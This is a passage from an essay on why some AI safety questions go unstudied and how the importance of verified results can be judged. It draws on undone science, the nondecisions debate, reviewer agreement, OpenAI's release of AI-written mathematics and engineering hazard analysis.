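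AI companies also have stronger reasons than tobacco companies did to want accurate answers to some safety questions. A customer whose files an AI agent deletes will complain the same day, while a smoker may not fall ill for decades. We might therefore expect companies to put more study into failures that customers notice quickly than into dangers that appear slowly or fall on other people. This is a guess based on incentives, though, and there is much less evidence about AI companies than about tobacco companies.

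AI companies can shape what outsiders learn without giving them any money, because nobody outside a company can study its unreleased models or internal data without its permission. The sugar industry never had this power, since any scientist could buy sugar and feed it to rats.

In 2026, for example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed employees and examined internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true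 figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Readers can't check most of the basis for this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

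Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. Details of how a company speeds up its research would be useful to competitors, and people who worry about the pace of AI development also have grounds to keep them secret. But the same reason could be used to remove embarrassing evidence, and a reader can't tell whether that happened. Readers can't check METR's work, so they have to trust its judgement. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second team with the same files might have reached a different estimate.

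Anthropic's account of its own progress shows how much wording can leave out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of the company's August risk report with the private version that METR read. In the public version, the company described the speed-up that AI gave its research as significant but still short of a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

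The comparison with tobacco fails in other respects. Anthropic gave METR access even though METR (2026) had publicly concluded in May that an earlier risk report from the company did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small survey. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Heavy redaction isn't inevitable either. Four companies, including Anthropic, took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, they had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

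Still, all of these assessments took place because a company agreed to them. If a company refuses to let an evaluator study a question, there may be no report to redact and no notice that anything is missing. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back might also avoid asking to study it. METR's criticisms suggest that it isn't easily intimidated, but we can't learn from them about questions that nobody proposed.

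O'Connor and Freeborn suggest that a public body could collect companies' research money and distribute it in the public interest, so that no company could choose its favourite scientists or overfund one part of a problem. The body could award some grants by lottery to avoid just rewarding laboratories that industry had already enriched. For AI, public funding would solve only part of the problem. A researcher with a public grant to study an unreleased model would still need the company's permission to use it, unless a law or binding agreement required the company to grant access without first approving the research question.

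## Why do some questions never get studied?

Sponsors are one reason researchers neglect some questions, but a question can go unstudied even if no company objects to it. Sociologists of science use the term "undone science" for research that some group has identified as worthwhile but that funders and scientists systematically leave unfunded, unfinished or ignored. David Hess developed the idea in 2007. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010), which Hess co-wrote, applies it to four cases.

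Hess argues that research needs increasingly expensive equipment and so depends on funders. People with wealth and political power set the priorities of public and private funders, so research tends to rest on their assumptions and serve their interests. This is only a tendency, because powerful people disagree with one another and some studies are cheap enough to do without a grant. The definition of neglected research requires only that some group thinks it is valuable, and the group may be wrong.

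### Testing chemicals one at a time

Jeff Howard, one of Frickel's co-authors, studied a dispute over chlorine. Thousands of industrial chemicals contain it, including the pesticide DDT, and scientists had found that some of them persisted around the Great Lakes and threatened wildlife and people. Regulators in the United States and Canada assessed each chemical separately and restricted it if evidence showed it was harmful. In the early 1990s, Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, which advises the two governments, proposed treating the chemicals as a class. Regulators would presume they were all dangerous, and industry would give up most major uses of chlorine. A company could keep a particular chemical by showing it was essential and safe.

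Every test of a single chemical can be sound, but there are tens of thousands of chlorinated substances, perhaps hundreds of thousands, including by-products and the substances they break down into. If there are 30,000 and laboratories can properly assess 100 a year, the work would take 300 years, even if nobody invented another one. Chemicals can also act together, and 30,000 substances make about 450 million pairs. Frickel and colleagues call this "undoable science", because nobody has the money or the technical means to finish it.

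Whether the research is feasible depends on whether regulators assess chemicals one at a time or restrict the whole class. If they assess them one at a time, they have to find the dangerous ones among all 30,000. If they restrict the class, only the chemicals that companies want to keep have to be examined. If there were 200 of those, the same laboratories would finish in two years, and the companies would have a commercial reason to pay. A chemical that nobody has studied stays on the market under the first rule but comes off it under the second.

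The industry replied that regulators have to assess each product's physical and chemical characteristics, and that any other approach was unscientific. The objection is reasonable, since two chemicals that both contain chlorine can behave very differently, and a rule against the whole class would probably remove some harmless products. But it doesn't make testing the chemicals one at a time any more feasible. The commission also argued that nobody can precisely predict or control the mixture of substances these industrial processes create, so a harmless product may come with harmful by-products.

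Research on alternatives to chlorine went undone for a different reason. It was technically feasible, but industry had spent about a century developing chlorine chemistry, and few scientists had the training or money to develop anything else. One person at the commission, who opposed its proposal, agreed that society could manage without chlorine but thought it wouldn't happen: "We're kind of, in a way, captives of our past."

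Greenpeace and the commission stopped promoting the proposal in the mid-1990s. A 2001 treaty required countries to phase out twelve pollutants. All twelve contained chlorine, but negotiators had chosen each one based on evidence about that substance alone. Thousands of less-studied chlorinated chemicals were still unregulated when Frickel and colleagues wrote. They warn that calling for more tests of individual chemicals can make the problem worse, because it supports a system that can never test them all.

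A developer that tests an AI model one prompt at a time has a similar problem, since there are far more possible prompts than chemicals. The developer could instead presume that a whole type of use, such as unattended access to bank accounts, is unsafe until someone shows otherwise. It would then need studies only of the uses it wanted to allow.

### Air, cancer and forbidden topics

People who live next to refineries often suspect that the fumes make them ill. Gwen Ottinger, who volunteered with two groups that help these residents, describes how they began collecting their own air samples in cheap devices called buckets. A bucket takes in air for a few minutes, so residents can use it during a fire or an accident. Regulators who want a broad picture of air quality usually sample for 24 hours every sixth day, so they miss anything that happens on the other five days.

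In 2001, activists reported that an air sample taken near a Louisiana refinery contained 29 times the legal limit of benzene, a toxic chemical. State officials rejected such comparisons because the legal limits apply to averages over eight hours or a year. They were right about the law, since ten minutes at 29 times an eight-hour limit, with no benzene for the rest of the period, averages about 0.6 times the limit. But the average doesn't tell residents whether those ten minutes can harm them, which is what they wanted to know.

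Official standards also helped the residents, whose results were harder to dismiss because their samples went through the same laboratory analysis as the regulators'. After residents of Norco, Louisiana, found high concentrations of toxic chemicals, Shell started an extensive monitoring programme there. But Shell's programme measured long-term averages too, so the effects of short peaks remained unstudied.

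Even a large and successful patient movement, such as the one for breast cancer, may not demand research that is missing. Sahra Gibbon spent several years studying a leading British breast cancer charity and found that few of the women involved wanted to influence what scientists studied. Many raised money for genetic research and thought it would be inappropriate to tell experts what to investigate. Meanwhile, possible environmental causes of the disease received little attention, and only a marginal part of the movement regarded this as a gap. Gibbon's interviews show that a lack of complaints is poor evidence that a field has covered everything patients need to know, though they don't show that environmental causes are important.

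Activists can also prevent research. Joanna Kempner and colleagues interviewed 41 researchers at prestigious American universities about "forbidden knowledge", meaning work they avoided because it was taboo or too contentious. Formal bans explained some of this avoidance, but more often researchers had seen a colleague attacked and decided to stay away from the topic. One worked only with animals such as mice and flies, avoiding primates for fear of animal rights activists. Some alcohol researchers wanted to test whether alcoholics could learn to drink in moderation, but many people in the United States consider anything short of abstinence unacceptable. Kempner chose the fields to find a range of experiences, so the interviews don't show how common this is. But they suggest that a topic can go unstudied because many researchers privately decide to avoid it, even if no funder rejects a proposal.

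### Three kinds of ignorance

The sociologist Matthias Gross has separate names for the different kinds of ignorance in these cases. "Nonknowledge" is something people know they don't know and consider worth finding out. "Negative knowledge" is something they judge dangerous or not worth pursuing. "Nescience" is a gap nobody has noticed.

A single question can be nonknowledge to one group and negative knowledge to another. The residents urgently wanted to know the effect of a ten-minute peak in benzene, which was irrelevant to an official who had to enforce an annual average. People therefore usually argue about undone science. More money might not settle the argument, because one side doesn't think the research is worth doing at any price.

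Some questions never get studied because no one thinks of them. People don't argue about this kind of ignorance, called nescience, until something goes wrong. *Why Science Does Not Know* (Wehling, 2021) gives the example of CFCs, chemicals first made in the late 1920s and praised for their stability. Scientists carried out some risk assessment before mass production began in the 1930s. But no one thought to ask whether CFCs might rise into the stratosphere, break apart there and release chlorine that destroys the ozone layer, so the question went unstudied without anyone having to suppress it.

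A rule against all chlorine-containing chemicals could have restricted CFCs even though nobody had foreseen that they would damage the ozone layer. Regulating a broad class of chemicals can therefore give some protection against unforeseen harms. In the 1930s, however, nobody had a good reason to propose such a rule.

### The second face of power

Political scientists had already argued about how to study things that don't happen. In the 1950s and early 1960s, American researchers disagreed about who ran the country's cities. Sociologists tended to find that a small elite did, while political scientists tended to find that power was spread widely. The political scientist Robert Dahl, for example, studied decisions in New Haven about redevelopment, schools and party nominations, and found that different people influenced each.

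In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) objected that such studies could detect only one face of power, which shows in who gets their way when officials make a decision. The second face shows in which issues never come up for decision. Keeping an issue off the agenda is a nondecision. If a town's leaders can limit the agenda to issues that don't threaten them, they can lose some of the votes without much harm.

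People can keep quiet about a grievance without being threatened. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, use the example of Springdale, a small town that two sociologists had studied. Its school administrators had serious grievances but kept quiet because they knew that rural values dominated the town, that few of its leaders were professionals and that it traditionally settled every issue by unanimous vote. A researcher who read the minutes of the town's meetings would have found no dispute about the schools.

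Matthew Crenson's 1971 book on air pollution is the best-known attempt to test the idea, and Lukes discusses it in detail in *Power* (2005). Crenson compared two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago passed an air pollution law in 1949, while Gary did not act until 1962. East Chicago had several steel companies, but Gary depended on one, US Steel, which had built the town.

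Crenson argued that US Steel delayed a pollution law in Gary mostly by doing nothing. People there expected the company to object, so for a long time they did not raise the issue. When activists later approached the company's executives, the executives agreed that pollution was terrible but never took a position. One activist regretted that there hadn't been a fight, because a fight might have achieved something.

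Gary also had a strong party organisation and East Chicago did not, so comparing the two towns couldn't separate the party's effect from the company's. Crenson therefore analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities, and found that air pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power. A strong party also tended to hold the issue back, except where industry was seen as powerful. In those cities, party leaders could use the issue to bargain with industry. Pollution also got less attention where people were concerned about business development, so one issue could push another off the agenda.

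This is fairly good evidence that an absence had a cause, but it doesn't rule out another explanation. People in a town with one large employer might prefer dirty air to losing their jobs. Lukes accepts Crenson's conclusion, assuming that cleaner air would not necessarily have meant unemployment. If the residents had good reason to think it would, some of their silence may have been a considered choice.

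Pollution can be assessed for each plant or for the whole area. E&E News' *Biden's other green promise* reports that regulators typically issue permits to each plant separately, without accounting for how pollution from several mills and factories accumulates. Every plant can therefore comply with its permit while nobody assesses the air that residents breathe.

### Can anyone observe a nondecision?

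Critics thought researchers could use nondecisions to prove almost anything. The political scientist Nelson Polsby had pointed out in 1963 that for every event there are infinitely many things that could have happened instead. An outsider who picks out a few of these as important may be describing their own preferences. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, added that the necessary data were hard or impossible to get, and that even the data researchers could get wouldn't reveal who had power. Suppose a theory predicts that poor residents will demand higher taxes on the rich, but they don't. Either someone has used power to keep them quiet or the theory is wrong, and Wolfinger saw no way to tell which.

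Wolfinger also complained that the definition had become too broad. In a 1970 book about Baltimore, Bachrach and Baratz had counted both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on task forces as nondecisions. They also included a business association's support for racial integration, arguing that it deepened a split between middle-class and militant black residents. Wolfinger wrote that under their new definition, decision-makers seemed to make a nondecision every time they won.

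Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, argued that studies of nondecisions confused two ways an issue can stay off a town's agenda. Powerful people may secretly keep it off, or the town's customs and institutions may do so without anyone controlling them. Debnam thought Crenson's study would be about power only if it could show that the inaction was intentional.

Bachrach and Baratz had anticipated part of this criticism in 1963. They agreed that nobody can see a nondecision, but argued that researchers can see both the grievance and the rules and values that keep it from becoming an issue. In Springdale, for instance, the sociologists could talk to the administrators and learn about the custom of unanimous votes. In their later reply, *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975), they denied that studying decisions is enough. They argued that in a reasonably stable society, people exercise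 power mainly by shaping or reinforcing the norms, procedures and institutions within which others make decisions. A researcher who takes those as given will miss this use of power.

Their method depended on finding people with grievances, and in 1970 they had written that if there is no open or hidden conflict, we should presume that people agree. In the 1975 reply, they conceded that their idea of people's interests was probably too narrow, because something may harm people who have no complaint about it.

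The critics were right that the 1970 definition was too loose to be useful. But as Lukes points out, someone may have kept an issue off the agenda even if that is difficult to prove. Wolfinger conceded in a later exchange that analysts who look only at open conflict miss many exercises of power.

### Suppressed or merely unpopular?

Lukes thinks that a claim of suppression needs a reason to believe that people would have acted differently without the alleged influence, and a mechanism by which it stopped them. Crenson offered East Chicago as evidence that people would have acted differently, and US Steel's reputation as the mechanism.

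The same approach can be used for research. Suppose nobody has studied how an AI company's model behaves when it runs unattended for a month. We could look for four kinds of evidence:

1. **Earlier demand.** Old grant applications, emails or workshop notes may show that someone wanted to do the study. In the case of tooth decay, scientists had discussed a test for ranking foods years before the government's dental institute began work on one.
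2. **A comparison.** If researchers elsewhere have similar tools and budgets but don't depend on the company, do they study the question? If they ignore it too, the company's influence is a less likely explanation.
3. **A mechanism.** Someone may have refused access, cut a budget or punished a colleague who raised the subject. Researchers may also have expected a bad reaction and never asked, so an investigator would need to interview them in confidence.
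4. **A change in conditions.** If a public funder offers money and guaranteed access, do researchers take up the question? Lukes gives a political example. Outsiders often believed that Indians of every caste accepted the caste system, but at various times many of the lowest-ranked people converted to religions that preached equality.

A question is probably unpopular if nobody asked for a study, independent researchers ignored it too, and an offer of money and access attracts no applicants. It is probably suppressed if several people proposed a study, the company refused them access for reasons that don't hold up, and work began as soon as the company lost its veto. Many real cases will fall between these. Lukes admits that such evidence will never be conclusive, and none of it can identify a question that nobody had thought of.

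Debnam seems too strict in demanding proof of intention. Lukes instead asks whether the people responsible could have known the consequences and acted differently. A drug company that never checks whether its product is dangerous still has power over its customers, because it could have checked. Cigarette companies did not have this power before anyone suspected that smoking might be harmful.

Whether a question was suppressed or unpopular matters for deciding whom to blame and how to fix the problem. But it makes little difference to someone who needs the answer now, as with the tooth decay research.

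### Gaps that nobody intends

The tendency to study what is easy to measure is known as the streetlight effect, after an old joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, even though he dropped them somewhere else. It could lead researchers to test an AI model only in short conversations because watching it work for a month costs far more, and to score only outright lies because half-truths are harder to recognise.

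The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1987 that scientists have to specify what they don't know before they can investigate it. As Wehling explains, this involves choosing, and scientists pass over some questions because they seem less important, but also because they are hard to study with established methods or likely to bring less funding or prestige.

Career incentives can leave a question unstudied even if everyone agrees it is important. Suppose a field has 100 researchers on three-year contracts. Each can choose a safe project that will almost certainly produce a paper within a year, or a hard one with a 10% chance of answering a crucial question. If 20 of them tried the hard project independently, there would be about an 88% chance that at least one would succeed. But each of the 20 would have a 90% chance of finishing the contract without a result, so all 100 may sensibly choose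 the safe project.

Researchers may not notice how much funding affects their choice of topic. Wehling describes a study in which June Jeon observed scientists who readily dropped a topic when its funding ended. They had come to believe that a mature scientist should always be open to new challenges, so moving to a better-funded topic felt like good professional conduct rather than giving in to pressure.

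Ludwik Fleck, a Polish bacteriologist, argued in 1935 that scientists learn a "thought style" from their community. Their training teaches them to recognise patterns that a beginner can't see, but it also makes them less able to notice whatever doesn't fit. Because nobody can become a scientist without such training, Fleck didn't regard this as carelessness. Even excellent research can therefore create blind spots.

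An AI research agent trained on the published literature would probably pick up many of the same habits, and a thousand copies of it would all have the same training. Fleck thought that scientists could not overcome this kind of ignorance from within their own thought style. Residents beside the Louisiana refineries had not been trained to think of air quality as an average, and they measured the air during the minutes when it seemed worst.

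## Can checking show that a result is important?

Lean will accept a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 as readily as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove, so passing the check doesn't show that anyone had a reason to want the theorem. The length of a proof is also a poor clue to the importance of its result. Anthropic's Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, but someone could write just as many lines about a calculation that nobody needs.

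A reader who knows only that a paper's code passed the check may not even be able to tell whether it proves the paper's main result. Xena describes an AI-written paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960. The Lean code supplied with the paper proves Corollary 5.4, which is impressive in itself but isn't the conjecture.

### What makes a truth worth finding

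In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi described how scientists judge one another's work. A contribution first has to be plausible enough to take seriously. Scientists then assess its scientific value, which combines accuracy, importance to the rest of science and the interest of the subject. A strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. Polanyi thought living things were more interesting than lifeless matter, but that physics compensated with greater accuracy and broader theories. Scientists also prize originality, which tends to conflict with plausibility because a surprising result is harder to believe. Verification helps with accuracy and plausibility, but someone still has to judge a result's importance, interest and originality.

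Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, asked how governments should choose between whole fields. *Criteria for Scientific Choice* (1963) distinguishes internal criteria, which specialists can apply within their field, from external ones. The internal criteria are whether the field is ready for progress and whether its scientists are competent. The external ones are what the field offers to technology, society and neighbouring sciences. Weinberg gave more weight to the external criteria because specialists on a panel usually share an enthusiasm for their subject. He rated molecular biology very highly on these criteria and high-energy physics poorly, despite the brilliance of its physicists.

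In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that science must aim at "significant" truths, since there are endless truths that nobody wants to know. He denied that any list of significant truths is right for all people at all times. Science resembles map-making in this respect. A map of underground railway lines and a map of rock types can both be accurate, but which one a person needs depends on whether they want to catch a train or dig a mine.

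Kitcher's standard for choosing research questions is "well-ordered science", which pursues the questions that people with different outlooks would choose together if they understood one another's needs and what the research could achieve. This joint choice is hypothetical and serves as an ideal for judging the questions that scientists actually study.

Nobody can observe an imaginary discussion, so if a company and its critics disagree about what to study, each can say that ideal deliberators would take its side. The philosopher Arnon Keren (2013) argued that none of the arguments available to Kitcher justifies measuring science against such a discussion. Even well-informed people are bad at foreseeing what research will be good for. Polanyi recalled appearing with Bertrand Russell on a BBC programme in January 1945, where someone asked what practical uses Einstein's theory of relativity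 might have. Neither could think of any, though the first atomic bomb exploded six months later.

These objections make it hard to use well-ordered science as a procedure, but they don't refute Kitcher's simpler claim that importance depends on what people want to know or do.

### How often experts agree

If importance is a matter of judgement, a developer could ask several experts how important a result is and see whether they agree. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar test, which recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications for cancer research. Before the reviewers met to discuss the applications, their scores for the same application were no more alike than their scores for different ones.

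This sounds worse than it is, because all 25 applications had eventually won funding. Strong applications differ less in quality, so reviewer error accounts for more of the variation in their scores. Suppose the true quality of applications has a standard deviation of 1, and so does each reviewer's error. True quality then accounts for half of the variance in scores. If a study includes only strong applications, whose quality has a standard deviation of 0.3, the share falls to 0.09 / 1.09, or about 8%. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee found this effect in other grant data (*When Zero May Not Be Zero*, 2021).

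NeurIPS, a leading conference on machine learning, ran a test with a wider range of quality. It had two committees independently review the same 166 papers in 2014 and the same 882 papers in 2021. The committees reached different decisions on roughly one paper in four, and a second run of the process would have turned down about half of the papers that got in (recounted in Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). If each committee had accepted a random 23% of papers, they would have disagreed on about 35% of decisions, and 77% of the papers accepted by one would have been rejected by the other. So the reviews contained real information, but the decisions also depended a lot on luck. The reviewers judged soundness and clarity as well as importance, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement was about importance.

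Cortes and Lawrence (2021) followed up the 2014 papers and found no correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among the accepted papers, but some correlation among the rejected ones. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones.

Weak agreement among reviewers doesn't make importance arbitrary. If true quality accounts for only 20% of the variance in one reviewer's scores, it accounts for 71% of the variance in the average of ten, provided their errors are independent. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that all ten share, such as a dislike of dull but necessary replications. Some disagreement isn't error, because reviewers may care about different uses of the research.

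Luck in reviewing matters more when papers are easy to produce. If an unimportant paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer whose agent submits 30 such papers has about a 96% chance of getting at least one accepted. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the developer doesn't have to disclose the rejections.

### What mathematicians made of 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all produced by an unreleased model. About 45% came with some Lean code. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said the company was also publishing statistics on the number of problems attempted. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) put that number at about 4,000, so readers could work out that the model had produced results on roughly 9% of the problems it attempted.

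They had known much less about an earlier release. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on problems that the company said were of "substantial interest" to mathematicians. Willison (2026) noted that it hadn't reported how many other problems the model had failed to solve. In *OpenAI, updated*, the mathematician Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems.

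The denominator helps in judging the model's ability, but not the importance of any of the 372 results. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) assess importance separately from correctness. Their first example is the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which limits where certain functions that govern the spacing of prime numbers can equal zero. They report that it has a Lean proof and that the formal statement leaves little room for trickery. Under other headings, they call its importance unprecedented because it makes certain many results that had depended on unproved assumptions. They also note that four other manuscripts in the release cite it. They say it has no practical value, and quote one opinion that the method contains little new.

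The mathematician Alex Kontorovich was also impressed, saying that a human who had done this would receive "an instant Fields Medal", according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026). None of the results solved a Millennium Prize Problem, however. Häggström (2026), in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, overstated the results by describing every paper as solving a famous and prestigious problem. OpenAI claimed full solutions for only 63% of the 372. But Leech and colleagues report that the release included proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems had ranked as most important.

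Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected responses from mathematicians during the first few days. Xiaolei Wu found that the model had solved almost all the major open problems in his field, group theory, while some people were still insisting that the solved problems in their own fields were not so important. Henry Wilton said of open problems, "The value they have is the value we have given them," and complained that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how it selected the problems or how often it failed. The total of 4,000 gives an overall failure rate, but it doesn't show how the 4,000 were chosen.

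Wilton's remark about value helps explain why mathematicians could judge the results so quickly. They had spent decades deciding which problems mattered before the model solved any of them. Alignment research is much younger and has few problems whose importance is as well established. If an agent proves a new theorem about a monitoring scheme, experts may have to work out from scratch whether anyone needed it.

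Even in mathematics, some of a result's value comes after the proof. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One of them, a faster method for the Fourier transform, is only a tiny bit faster than the old one. But he was confident that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all the papers would find new uses for them, some practical. At the time, hardly anyone understood any of the proofs. A week earlier, a mathematicians' advisory group that had received more than 600 replies to a survey of the profession argued in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) that human understanding remained of paramount importance.

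As proofs become easier to produce, mathematicians may also change what they value. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), written after 32 mathematicians met in late October, says the relative merits of different kinds of work are evolving rapidly. Posing a good conjecture or explaining a proof might now deserve more credit than finding a proof. People also have to choose what to check. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to put mathematics into Lean, but warn that doing it hastily and badly would waste resources and probably cause lasting damage.

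### Two papers a month

Experts can assess 372 famous problems because the problems attract attention. There are far more papers than that, and most don't attract attention. arXiv, the website where many scientists post papers before peer review, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that the September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators, and that AI tools helped cause the increase in submissions.

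From 1 October, arXiv therefore limited each submitter to two papers a month. It called the limit a stopgap while it worked out better rules and improved its moderation. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) noticed that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of large collaborations can get round it by taking turns to submit.

Avasthi (2026) objected that the amount of science entering the record would now depend on how much time moderators have, instead of on how much science people are doing. A fixed limit treats an important paper and a trivial one alike, so a scientist with three important results has to hold one back. But a computer can enforce a fixed limit. A limit based on importance would require moderators to make thousands of the judgements on which the NeurIPS committees so often disagreed.

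### Working code and rejected papers

OpenAI's model had clearly stated problems to solve, and a proof either solved one or didn't. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on questions where the agents also had to decide what would count as a good answer. These were the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built to handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, and a separate budget for experiments. An original author then reviewed each agent's paper as a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation, because the agent works on the same question as the original researchers without seeing their work.

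The agents completed all the engineering. They fixed faults in rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result in their papers. A review of their logs found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The human reviewers admired the literature searches and found a few minor results interesting, but they still rejected both papers. The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and both scored 2 out of 4 for importance.

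The study of changing data had a problem besides importance. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal would. The reviewer called this a "proof by example". The failures were real, but they are little evidence about the signals the agent didn't try.

The agents also had poor judgement about which criticisms mattered. The AI reviewers they could consult raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. But the most damaging faults were listed among many minor ones, and the agents treated them as similarly serious. They responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Narrowing a claim makes it easier to verify, but can also make it less important.

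Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and they had already chosen their own approaches to the questions. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures appeared. Stronger models have come out since, so the results may already understate what agents can do. But they show that an agent can report its work honestly and reproducibly without producing a paper that experts in the subject want.

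### Waiting to see what people use

Someone who favours verification could reply that nobody needs to judge importance in advance, because people will use the results that matter and we can observe which ones they use. Roman Sauer, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, used a favourite technique in a paper on the curvature of shapes, written with Sabine Braun. In October he found that technique and paper in OpenAI's solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. It's hard to see how the paper's original reviewers could have predicted this.

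Later use is a good but imperfect test of a result's importance. Researchers can't use a result they haven't read, and they may cite a fashionable paper more often than a better one. The test can also take decades. Relativity was already 40 years old when Polanyi and Russell failed to think of a use for it.

A developer who has to decide next month whether to deploy a model can't wait that long. They can learn from use if they would notice a mistake quickly and could easily undo the decision. For example, they could release the model to a few hundred testers and see which of the agent's fifty results predicted the failures the testers report. This won't work if the first sign of a mistake would be the disaster the research was meant to prevent. Suppose the agent finds a training method that stops a model organism from scheming. If the developer relies on the method and it doesn't work on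 the real model, they may find out only after that model has done serious harm.

Before commissioning a study, the developer can at least ask whether any result would change the decision. Suppose they think there is an 80% chance that the model is safe, and will deploy it only above 95%. They can choose between two tests, each of which a safe model would pass 90% of the time. An unsafe model would pass the first test 10% of the time and the second 60% of the time. A pass on the first test raises the probability of safety to 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.02) ≈ 0.97, so the developer would deploy. A pass on the second raises it only to 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.12) ≈ 0.86, so the developer would withhold the model whatever the result. The second test's result could matter in combination with others, but by itself it is unimportant to this decision, even if every checker confirms it. People can dispute the figures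 in this calculation, and the initial 80% will be too high if it leaves out a danger that nobody has thought of.

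## Can anyone show that a list of dangers is complete?

Engineers who design aircraft, chemical plants and medical devices have to work out what could go wrong before anyone gets hurt. They once relied mainly on experienced people to think through a design. Since the 1940s they have developed more systematic methods of hazard identification, in which they usually divide a system into pieces and ask the same questions about each one.

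### Three ways to examine a pump

One example is a hospital pump that gives a patient a painkiller. It has a bag of the drug, a motor that pushes the drug through a tube into a vein, a sensor that measures the flow, and a controller that adjusts the motor to match the rate a nurse enters. The patient can press a button for an extra dose.

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which the US military introduced in the late 1940s, analysts ask how each part could fail and what would happen next. If the motor jams, the patient is left in pain. If the sensor reads too low, the controller speeds up the motor and the patient gets an overdose.

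Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the 1960s. Analysts start with what is supposed to happen, such as "the drug flows from the bag to the vein at the set rate", and combine it with guide words: no, more, less, reverse, as well as, part of, other than. "Reverse" suggests blood flowing back into the tube, "as well as" an air bubble, and "other than" the wrong drug. A bag of the wrong drug isn't a failure of any part of the pump, so an FMEA could easily miss it.

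System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at MIT, treats an accident as a loss of control. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls what. Here the nurse instructs the controller, which drives the motor. For each command, they ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, give it, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late. Then they look for ways each dangerous case could happen. Suppose the nurse wants to give 5 milligrams an hour, but the pump is set in millilitres an hour and each millilitre contains 10 milligrams. If the nurse types 5, the patient gets ten times the intended dose, even though every part works and the drug flows at the set rate.

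Hospitals have also dealt with relatives who press the button while the patient sleeps. The button is fairly safe when only the patient presses it, because someone who has had too much painkiller usually falls asleep and stops. Analysts could find this danger with any of the three methods, but only if somebody considered that a relative might press the button.

### How much do different lists overlap?

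In 2014, Henry Potts and colleagues reported on two workshops that assessed risks at the same clinic for patients on blood-thinning drugs. One used a version of FMEA designed for healthcare and listed 72 risks. The other used a structured "what if" method and listed 61. Fewer than half of the risks on either list were also on the other, so the lists shared at most 30. The FMEA workshop therefore missed at least 31 risks that the other found, and the "what if" workshop missed at least 42. Neither list overlapped much with the risks identified by staff interviews and earlier investigations at the clinic.

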